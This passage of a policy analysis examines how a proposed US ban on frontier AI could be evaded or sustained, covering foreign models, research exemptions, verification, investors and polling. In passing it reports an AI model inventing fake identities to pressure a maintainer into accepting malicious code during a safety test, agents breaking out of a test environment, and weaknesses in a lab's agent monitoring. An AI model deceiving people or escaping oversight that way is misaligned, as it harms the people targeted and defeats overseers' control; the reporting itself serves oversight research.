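Even if every company in a country obeyed the ban, people there could use models from other countries. The closest historical case is Italy's suspension of ChatGPT. On March 31, 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, mainly over privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

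In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) collected hourly data on the work of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in output in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as a public holiday. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

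Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined daily Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They compared Italy with a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of other countries chosen to resemble Italy before the ban. Use of tools for bypassing censorship rose significantly. Their explanation is that people quickly found ways around the block but lost working time doing so.

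A larger study gave a more mixed result than the 50% drop. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users to measure both the quantity and quality of their code. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. The evidence that people evaded the block is more relevant here than either productivity estimate, but it comes from national totals, so it does not show how many of the programmers returned to ChatGPT and how many went back to their old methods.

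Italy's case is also a poor guide to a ban in the country where the models are made. OpenAI kept running ChatGPT everywhere else, so people in Italy could still use it by appearing to be abroad. If American law stopped American companies from offering a model anywhere, disguising one's location would not restore access. Users would need a foreign model or one that was already available to download.

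The further foreign models lag behind American ones, the more Americans would lose by switching. If Amodei is right about the size of the American lead, and Chinese developers kept up their pace while the United States stopped, Americans could probably find a foreign substitute for the best banned model within about a year. An open-weight substitute would be especially hard to block, since users could run it without a foreign service.

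Governments could still limit this kind of leakage. They could forbid cloud companies from hosting banned models, have the models removed from app stores, and prohibit their use in regulated industries. Large firms would mostly obey because they have auditors, insurers and contracts. A ban that individuals could evade might therefore still prevent most commercial use. That would be enough to protect some jobs or slow AI's spread through the economy, but it would be much less reassuring if one criminal group with a capable open-weight model could cause a catastrophe.

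## How research exemptions and internal use could hollow out a ban

People could use foreign and open-weight models to get around a ban. Companies could also weaken it legally, because a law against releasing models does not stop them from using their own internally.

Suppose Congress passed Hawley's bill and added a ban on releasing models that fail the government's tests. A company whose newest model failed could not sell it, but could run thousands of copies on its own machines to write code, design experiments and help train a successor. The chips that would have served customers would be free for this work. OpenAI reportedly chose to do something similar with the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra.

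### How much AI speeds up AI research

The size of this gap depends on how much the models help. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

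Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

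These numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Readers also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative.

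If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra speed. If the two inputs used to contribute equally, doubling the total pace means tripling the contribution from methods (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3).

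Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To find methods two to three times as fast with the same compute, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. She raises this estimate to about ten times because the easy ideas would run out sooner.

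Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's estimate, but people are bad at judging this. In a METR experiment published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

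Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, defined as roughly a doubling that plausibly comes from automated research. The company said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

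Google was more cautious in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), finding no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026), an internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

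Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on November 29, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both accounts could be true. If good ideas get harder to find, a laboratory may need increasing help from AI just to maintain its pace, and a steady index would not show that help.

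### Where existing laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A separate clause exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university model that nobody sells clearly qualifies. A company might argue that a model it uses only to invent better training methods also qualifies, because the Act does not define scientific research.

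That argument would fail if the company also sold the model or used it to write product code, because research would no longer be the sole purpose. The Act's preamble also weakens the argument. Under it, providers have fewer duties when they use a general-purpose model purely internally, but models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, should always meet the relevant obligations. These obligations cover testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports, so a company that met them could still use the model in its own research.

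California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, deals with internal use more directly. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a company that only uses its own model has not deployed it. But frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

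SB 53 gives officials information about internal use but not the power to stop it. It also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold.

S. 5493 would close the gap completely, because it also forbids internal use and counts the ability to automate AI research as a banned trait. It makes no exception based on the owner's purpose, so it would apparently treat a safety laboratory like a company selling the same system. Protecting the laboratory would require a research exemption worded so that companies could not use it too.

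### Scientific permits under the whaling moratorium

The 1946 whaling treaty shows how a research exemption can weaken a ban. Article VIII lets any member government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government itself sets the number of whales and the other conditions. The hunters must process the carcasses as far as practicable, so they can sell the meat. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, starting with the 1985–86 season, but left the permit clause in force.

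Japan stopped commercial whaling in the Antarctic in 1987 and began a research programme there, called JARPA, the same year. Over 18 seasons its ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales, as the annual target rose from about 300 to 400. In 2005 a second programme, JARPA II, raised the target to about 850 minkes, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. On March 31, 2014, the judges ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the JARPA II whaling permits were not "for purposes of" scientific research. They accepted that the programme broadly involved science, and asked whether its design and conduct were reasonable ways to achieve its stated aims, without trying to establish Japan's motives. Japan had paid little attention to non-lethal methods and had not adequately justified its sample sizes. It had also left the programme unchanged when its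 ships caught far fewer whales than it had said the science required. By then JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it.

The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan complied, then started a new programme in the 2015–16 season with a quota of 333 minke whales a year. It also withdrew disputes about marine life from the court's jurisdiction. In December 2018 it announced that it would leave the treaty, and in July 2019 it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and gave up the Antarctic hunt.

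The moratorium still reduced the catch despite the exemption. Japanese ships killed nearly 2,000 Antarctic minke whales in their last commercial season and 273 in the first research season. But the permits also preserved ships, crews and a market for the meat for three decades, which made it much easier to return to commercial hunting. An AI company that kept its researchers and data centres busy under an exemption would similarly find it easier to resume deployment when a ban ended.

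The whaling comparison understates the risk of an AI exemption. Officials can count dead whales, and each whale provides meat only once, but a company that discovers a training method in exempt research can copy it, hide it and apply it to every later model. Demand for whale meat was also shrinking, whereas the reward for abusing an AI exemption would probably keep growing.

In another respect the comparison is too pessimistic. Japan issued permits to its own whalers and no other country could block those permits, but an American agency could reject a company's application and send inspectors. The whaling case is therefore a better guide to a treaty than to a domestic law. But an agency would have to act much faster than the court did. The case took nearly four years, and in that time a company moving at METR's estimated pace would make about as much progress as used to take eight years.

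### Checking what researchers do

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with limits on research. Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, leaves open which research to forbid and considers three possible violators: a government with a secret project, a known AI company that generally obeys the law, and rogue academics with few resources.

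Detection is difficult because useful experiments can be small. Scher cites an estimate by his colleague Peter Barnett that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations, to develop. MIRI's own draft treaty would not require owners to register so few chips or report training runs that small, so those methods could have been developed on hardware that no inspector would have visited. Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters.

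However, many ideas work in a small experiment and fail in a large one. Researchers who want to know whether an idea will improve a frontier model eventually need a bigger test, which is easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups, a few of which don't verify anything but would still make violations less likely:

| Target | Number | Leading examples | Main intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
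| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews | Searches, sting operations and lie detector tests |
| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors | Monitoring software on work devices, offices without personal phones |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, monitoring of what models write | Automated reading of users' requests and the answers |
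| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research away from violators | Secrecy in a field that often publishes openly |

Governments could set up enforcement methods that rely on people fairly quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Auditors inside AI companies would resemble the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Companies could also have several employees sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, which would cost little but wouldn't catch a competent cheat. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than it looks, because members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state but none has ever done so.

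Scher prefers automated checks for declared companies. An AI system would read the company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would see few trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted everything and that nobody could fool the reviewing system.

Scher also favours reviewing training runs for new methods. A secret group might discover a method on a handful of chips, but would need a large data centre to benefit fully from it. If inspectors monitored all the large data centres, they could refuse any run that used a method unknown before the ban. Checks on declared chips would not cover hidden ones, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

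Enforcement methods that rely on people will become less effective as AI takes over more of the research. Secret projects now need experts and chips, but later they may need only chips, and a project with few people has few potential informants. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If Cotra is right about the tenfold speed-up, a tenth of the researchers could still do as much work as the whole field did without AI's help, although they would have far less compute for experiments.

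Scher warns that governments could use the intrusive methods for political repression, excessive surveillance or suppressing legitimate research. He thinks whistleblower channels carry little of this risk. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, so some supervision would be easier to accept if research were automated.

### Letting safety researchers use strong models

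A ban with no exemption would be simpler to enforce, but it would make some dangers harder to discover. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in its system for monitoring its own agents. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Researchers would probably have missed that behaviour if they had studied only much weaker models. They would also need capable systems to demonstrate the alignment progress that MIRI suggests as a condition for ending its proposed treaty.

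Safety research can also make AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. This technique helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. A model that can do safety research by itself can probably do other AI research too.

MIRI's draft treaty allows borderline work under supervision. In Scher's version, researchers would register their plans in advance and submit their results before publication. Registration would mostly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it harder for a team caught doing unregistered work to blame a misunderstanding. The whaling case suggests also requiring applicants to get a permit from someone other than their own government or company, and to justify the scale of their work. A study of deception might need a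 few hundred copies of a model, but it would be unlikely to need a hundred thousand copies writing training code.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter exemption. Each member may keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and inspectors visit the sites that make them. An AI law could similarly cap the compute that exempt laboratories use to run restricted models. Barnett's estimate suggests that laboratories could still discover some new methods under a low cap. But the cap would stop a company from using the exemption to run an automated research department.

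Exempt researchers could instead work at the developer, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, and run tests on its machines without taking the parameters away. Similarly, under SB 53, giving an outsider a frontier model mainly to develop or evaluate it already does not count as deployment.

The rules could also let people study a model without letting them use it for other work. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, would check each request, allowing a researcher to test whether the model lies but blocking a request to improve a training method. Amodei's waiting period makes a similar distinction for 60 to 90 days. Scher points out that many companies already run classifiers to catch other kinds of misuse, so adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the classifiers covered every chip would be much harder, and users might disguise their requests.

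Developers could instead build models that are poor at AI research. Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and capping the model's score on tests of AI research. But no current test can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. Researchers studying a model that could barely program would also learn little about the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment.

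Regulators would need to know how much of a company's work actually went into safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. An agency that granted research exemptions would need the legal power to complete such a check even if the company wanted to stop it.

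## How investors could sustain or weaken a ban

A company that keeps a banned model for its own research still has to pay for chips, electricity and staff. If it cannot sell the model, the money must come from its older products or from investors. Investors might leave, because a ban on release removes the revenue that was going to repay them. Development would then slow even if the law allowed training. Alternatively, investors might treat the ban as temporary and keep funding research, chips and data centres so that their company is ahead when it ends.

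### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's accounts show how heavily a leading developer can depend on future sales. It had revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At that rate, about $68 billion a year, the commitments equal roughly 13 years of revenue. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute outside those commitments, which would bring the total to more than 15 years of revenue.

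Anthropic may still be able to pay, because the payments will presumably be spread over many years and its revenue has grown quickly, from only $1.4 billion a quarter a year earlier. If annual revenue doubled every year from its current rate, the next three years would bring in about $950 billion. But Anthropic has other costs too. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, and its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to 47%, from 144% the quarter before (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A ban that stopped this growth for long would probably force the company to renegotiate its contracts or default on some of them.

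Shareholders are also counting on growth. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the valuation it sought in its stock market launch from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The lower range is still about 19 to 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If investors would pay five times revenue for a company with no prospect of growth (an assumption that is perhaps generous), Anthropic would be worth about $340 billion, roughly three-quarters less than the lower range.

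The money would run out at a rate that depended on which models the ban covered. If it covered only new models, Anthropic could keep selling its existing ones. MacCarthy and Klaus think these are good enough for almost all normal business uses. They note that spending on Fable 5, which they describe as Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. That suggests most customers are content with cheaper models.

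Income from models released before the ban would probably shrink. Some corporate customers are already moving to open-weight models to save money. The price Anthropic charges for processing text has fallen by 49% since late August, according to *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). A company that could not release anything better would have to keep cutting prices as foreign competitors caught up.

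A ban on models already in use would cut revenue far more suddenly. As written, S. 5493 would outlaw today's frontier models. Anthropic takes in about $5.7 billion a month, and much of that could disappear while lease payments continued. Google and Meta could hold out longer because advertising covers many of their expenses. The prediction that investors would pull their money out is therefore most convincing for a broad ban and for companies that sell little besides AI.

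### When it pays to wait

An investor's patience depends mainly on how long the ban is likely to last. Suppose investors want a return of 15% a year. A profit of $100 is worth $87 to them today if it arrives in one year, $50 if it arrives in five and $25 if it arrives in ten. If they also see only an even chance that the government will ever lift the ban, the five-year figure falls to $25, and they still have to pay for staff and chips in the meantime. A six-month moratorium would therefore drive away few investors, but a prohibition that lasted until scientists agreed on how to control superintelligence would drive away many more.

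The best real example of investors willing to wait for returns is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded in June 2024. Its only stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence. It has no revenue and does not plan to sell AI products soon, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Investors still gave it $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, which rose to about $30 billion by 2025.

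In July 2026 the chip designer Nvidia bought a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence (SSI). SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Several news organisations put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion, on top of about $7 billion SSI had already raised. In late August *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) suggested that a first product might be near, but SSI does not appear to have launched one since.

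So investors will pay for at least two years of frontier research without any sales. But no law stopped Safe Superintelligence from selling a model, and its backers could hope for a product at any time. The sums are also small for the industry. Seven billion dollars is less than half of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter and less than 1% of its commitments. Patient investors could fund a few research laboratories during a ban, but they would struggle to pay for everything the large companies have ordered.

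Unlike most investors, Nvidia also has chip sales to protect, because it supplies the chips that Safe Superintelligence will use. If a ban cut off the laboratories' revenue, chip makers might protect their own sales by lending the laboratories money or taking shares as payment.

In June 2026, the US government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene. He thought the two sides would "kiss and make up" within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the following quarter, and the company went public in November. Investors evidently treated the interruption as temporary, but their response to it is very weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban lasting years.

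### The fall in technology shares in November 2026

Share prices give some idea of how investors respond to the prospect of longer restrictions. On November 5, two days after midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 5%. The broader S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Estimates of the loss in market value range from more than $2 trillion (NPR, *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*, 2026) to more than $3 trillion.

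Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, attributed the selloff to fear that the election would slow the AI boom or end it early. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, had expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2028 or 2029, but now expected it to peak in 2027. He estimated that companies would drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States, but still thought the largest companies would easily spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

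MacCarthy and Klaus reject this explanation and blame weak returns. In mid-October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI chips, then fell 17%, weeks before the election.

The timing points to regulation as the trigger on November 5, because Gartner's estimate was already three weeks old. But shares had risen the day before, when investors already knew who had won. NPR attributes that rise to relief that control of Congress was not in doubt. The pattern of losses fits either explanation. Nvidia fell 8% and the chip makers AMD and Micron about 14%, while Microsoft fell only 2.8%. Companies that equip new data centres would suffer most whether governments limited building or the industry had planned too many.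 Most likely, investors already doubted the returns and the election gave them a reason to sell.

The episode is only indirect evidence about a ban on release, because the voters had objected to data centres. Limits on construction can make existing data centres more valuable. CoreWeave's shares rose 30.8% over the following week, more than making up their post-election loss (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). CoreWeave's chief executive said the company was "largely sold out through 2027", and prices for its older chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter. A ban on new models would reduce demand for chips rather than supply, so chip owners could not expect a similar recovery.

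Prices soon reversed again. By late November SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, had cut its asking price to smaller customers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, Parekh reports. CoreWeave's shares fell 11% in a day, and Anthropic's closed below their IPO price. Investors were now worried about a glut. Markets clearly react to the prospect of restrictions before any law exists, but the November fall had so many other causes that it cannot be used to estimate how much money a release ban would drive away.

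### Moving abroad, buying early and lobbying

Investors and companies could also try to avoid a ban or shorten it. Oreskovic reports that the day after the election, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said all the hyperscalers, the largest data centre operators, were now considering whether they needed to build outside the United States. Building abroad would be a natural response to a moratorium on American construction, although the data centre bill would block chip exports to countries without comparable laws.

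Building models abroad would do little to evade a ban on releasing them to Americans, since the law could apply to the sale wherever the computers were. A company would have to give up its American customers or move its researchers and headquarters too. Investors can move their money more easily, because they can buy a stake in a foreign laboratory within weeks, and some companies already have a base abroad, including Safe Superintelligence in Tel Aviv.

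Governments can restrict some of this activity abroad. New American rules stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in data centres in Southeast Asia. The United States could write a similar rule for American companies that moved there, at least while the data centres relied on American chips.

A company that expected restrictions might also buy chips before it needed them. Buyers already reserve capacity years ahead. Thoelcke reports that CoreWeave has about $132.5 billion in contracted future revenue and that Oracle has renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. The prospect of a construction ban would encourage more early orders, because installed chips would become scarcer.

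But few companies would leave chips idle through a ban of several years, because holding them is expensive. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older Nvidia H200s, which SpaceX is now offering to others for about $5 an hour each. Renting all of them for a year at that price would cost about $2.2 billion. Old chips also lose value as newer ones arrive, and JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

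Companies could use their chips to run existing models during the ban and switch to training when it ended, which might increase the jump in capability. A ban that covered only new models would leave them with the income to pay for a stockpile. If the ban also covered models in use, many companies would probably return chips early. Either side can end SpaceX's contracts with 90 days' notice, so returning chips under them would be easy.

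Debt would give companies a reason to lobby against the ban. CoreWeave plans to borrow at least $4 billion more, and it will owe interest whether or not its customers can release new models. Anthropic's suppliers are counting on income from its commitments. Chip designers, cloud companies, builders and lenders would have reason to ask Congress for exemptions or an early end to the ban. They would presumably push harder the more they had spent before it began.

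Debt could also make some companies more willing to accept limits. MacCarthy and Klaus quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks the backlash against data centres "might save them from themselves" by preventing a glut. They argue that developers spend so much on training partly because they fear being overtaken. A ban on everyone's new models would remove some of that fear. A company with popular products and large debts might welcome it, as long as it could keep selling its existing models.

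### Making it illegal to fund a banned system

S. 5493 bans funding as well as development, so investors who would rather wait out the ban could not legally pay a company to build a forbidden model and keep it ready for release afterwards. Much of the preparation would remain legal, because they could still buy chips, build data centres or support permitted research.

To convict an investor, prosecutors would have to prove that the system had a banned trait, that the investor had funded the system, and that the investor had been at least reckless. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

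The hardest part of banning investors from funding a prohibited system may be linking their money to it. Someone who buys Alphabet shares on the stock exchange pays another shareholder, not Google. A bank that lends money for a data centre may not know which models will run there. Unless Congress defined "fund" carefully, courts would have to decide which of these transactions counted. Courts also presume that American statutes apply only within the United States, so Congress should say explicitly if it wants to cover an American's stake in a foreign laboratory.

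Safe Superintelligence, for example, keeps its research secret, so an ordinary shareholder could plausibly deny knowing that the company had built a banned system. Nvidia would find that harder because it examined the company's confidential research closely before agreeing to invest. Investors might respond by asking fewer questions, although courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Existing rules on sanctions and weapons mostly give investors clearer instructions:

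| Rule | What investors may not do | State of mind required | Ordinary share purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 | Fund any system with a listed trait | Recklessness is enough for prison | Unclear |
| US financial sanctions | Deal with people and companies on a government list | None for civil fines; wilfulness for prison | Forbidden if the company is on the list |
| US rule on investment in Chinese technology, in force since January 2025 | Make certain investments in Chinese companies, including developers of AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Knowledge, or reason to know | Mostly exempt if the shares trade publicly |
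| Swiss law on prohibited weapons | Finance the development or manufacture of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions | Intent | Allowed unless meant to get around the ban |

The rule on Chinese technology is the closest precedent. It already ties a ban on funding to the same compute threshold that S. 5493 uses for its pause. An investor can ask a company how much compute it used, but nobody can easily check whether a secret model deceives people.

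Sanctions are easier still to follow because banks can compare every customer with the published list. The maximum prison term for wilful violations is 20 years, the same as in S. 5493. An AI agency could publish a similar list of forbidden projects, and banks would do much of the enforcement. But the government would have to keep the list up to date. Belgium banned investment in makers of cluster munitions in 2007 and promised a public list of the companies, but went years without publishing one.

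No list would include a project that officials had not discovered. A funding ban would also do little to stop Google or Meta from paying for forbidden research out of their advertising profits. The ban on development would still apply to them, but officials would have to find the work itself, because there would be no outside investor to question.

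## How public opinion and rising capability would affect the pressure to deploy

Investors and chip makers would press Congress to end a ban, but members of Congress also answer to voters, and most voters want AI restricted. Whether a ban lasts depends partly on how strongly voters want restrictions and how they react as AI becomes more capable.

### What people tell pollsters

A week after Sanders and Casar announced S. 5493, the firm Data for Progress polled likely voters and found that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a poll a few weeks later, in which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence alone. *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (Slashdot, 2025) describes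 a YouGov survey in Britain. For *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), pollsters made people choose between two policies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a poll by the polling centre AP-NORC, which asked only about the speed of development.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 US likely voters | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
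| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 US registered voters | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% oppose |
| YouGov, early 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Ban the development of "smarter-than-human" AI? | 60% support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
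| Same survey | Same | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

The two AI Policy Institute results are the most useful for judging how long a ban would last. Respondents preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 46 points, but preferred standards to the same ban by 45. Many people who support a ban in a poll seem to want somebody to control AI, and would accept a milder law that did so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

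However, the survey's choice between a ban and standards somewhat favored standards. The pollsters described standards that would prevent AI from evading human control or helping to create bioweapons. Developers do not yet know how to guarantee that, which is why supporters of a ban want one. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Someone could hold that view and still choose the standards, believing they would work.

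Some of these polls also come from groups with a stake in the answer. ControlAI, which drafted the British bill, commissioned YouGov's British polling. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% of Britons favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence, 13 points more than favoured a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Opponents of restrictions complain about such polling. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) points out that Blue Rose Research ran one American AI survey to find the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats", according to the survey's last slide. AP-NORC's survey is probably the most reliable in the table, because its panel is a random sample of the population rather than volunteers, but its question was the mildest.

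Opinion outside the United States is less hostile to AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a poll by Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe, where more than 40% of people in several countries had no firm view. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that people in Southeast Asia were the most optimistic. An international ban would therefore need support from governments whose voters are less worried than Americans are.

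### China, jobs and medicine

In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). In a survey a year earlier, most voters had also wanted the country to keep its lead, but when they had to choose, most chose safety. However, voters were asked about stricter rules, which are a much smaller sacrifice than a ban, and about a lead that the country might lose in the future.

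Many Americans think their country has already lost its lead in AI. In June, 36% of 3,488 adults said China was more advanced in AI and only 12% said the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another third were not sure. So a report that China was ahead would shock the public less than it would shock officials, who believe the opposite. Still, 43% of adults and 54% of Republicans called American leadership extremely or very important, so a ban would probably lose Republican support first.

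Some of that support might survive if China were bound too. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. This suggests that MIRI's treaty would keep more of their support than S. 5493, under which the United States would stop first.

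Fear for jobs would help to keep a ban in place even if fear of catastrophe faded. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said the government should give high priority to protecting workers. About as many said so of keeping AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the article imagined "a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the interstate day and night.

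That fear might also be easier to address with something less than a ban. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between no local data centres and data centres without AI rules, 57% chose to have none. Only 38% chose none when the alternative was data centres with safety rules and job protections such as retraining. The ban was worded identically both times, so the 19-point drop reflects the change in the alternative. The pollsters offered the safety rules and job protections together, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the job protections.

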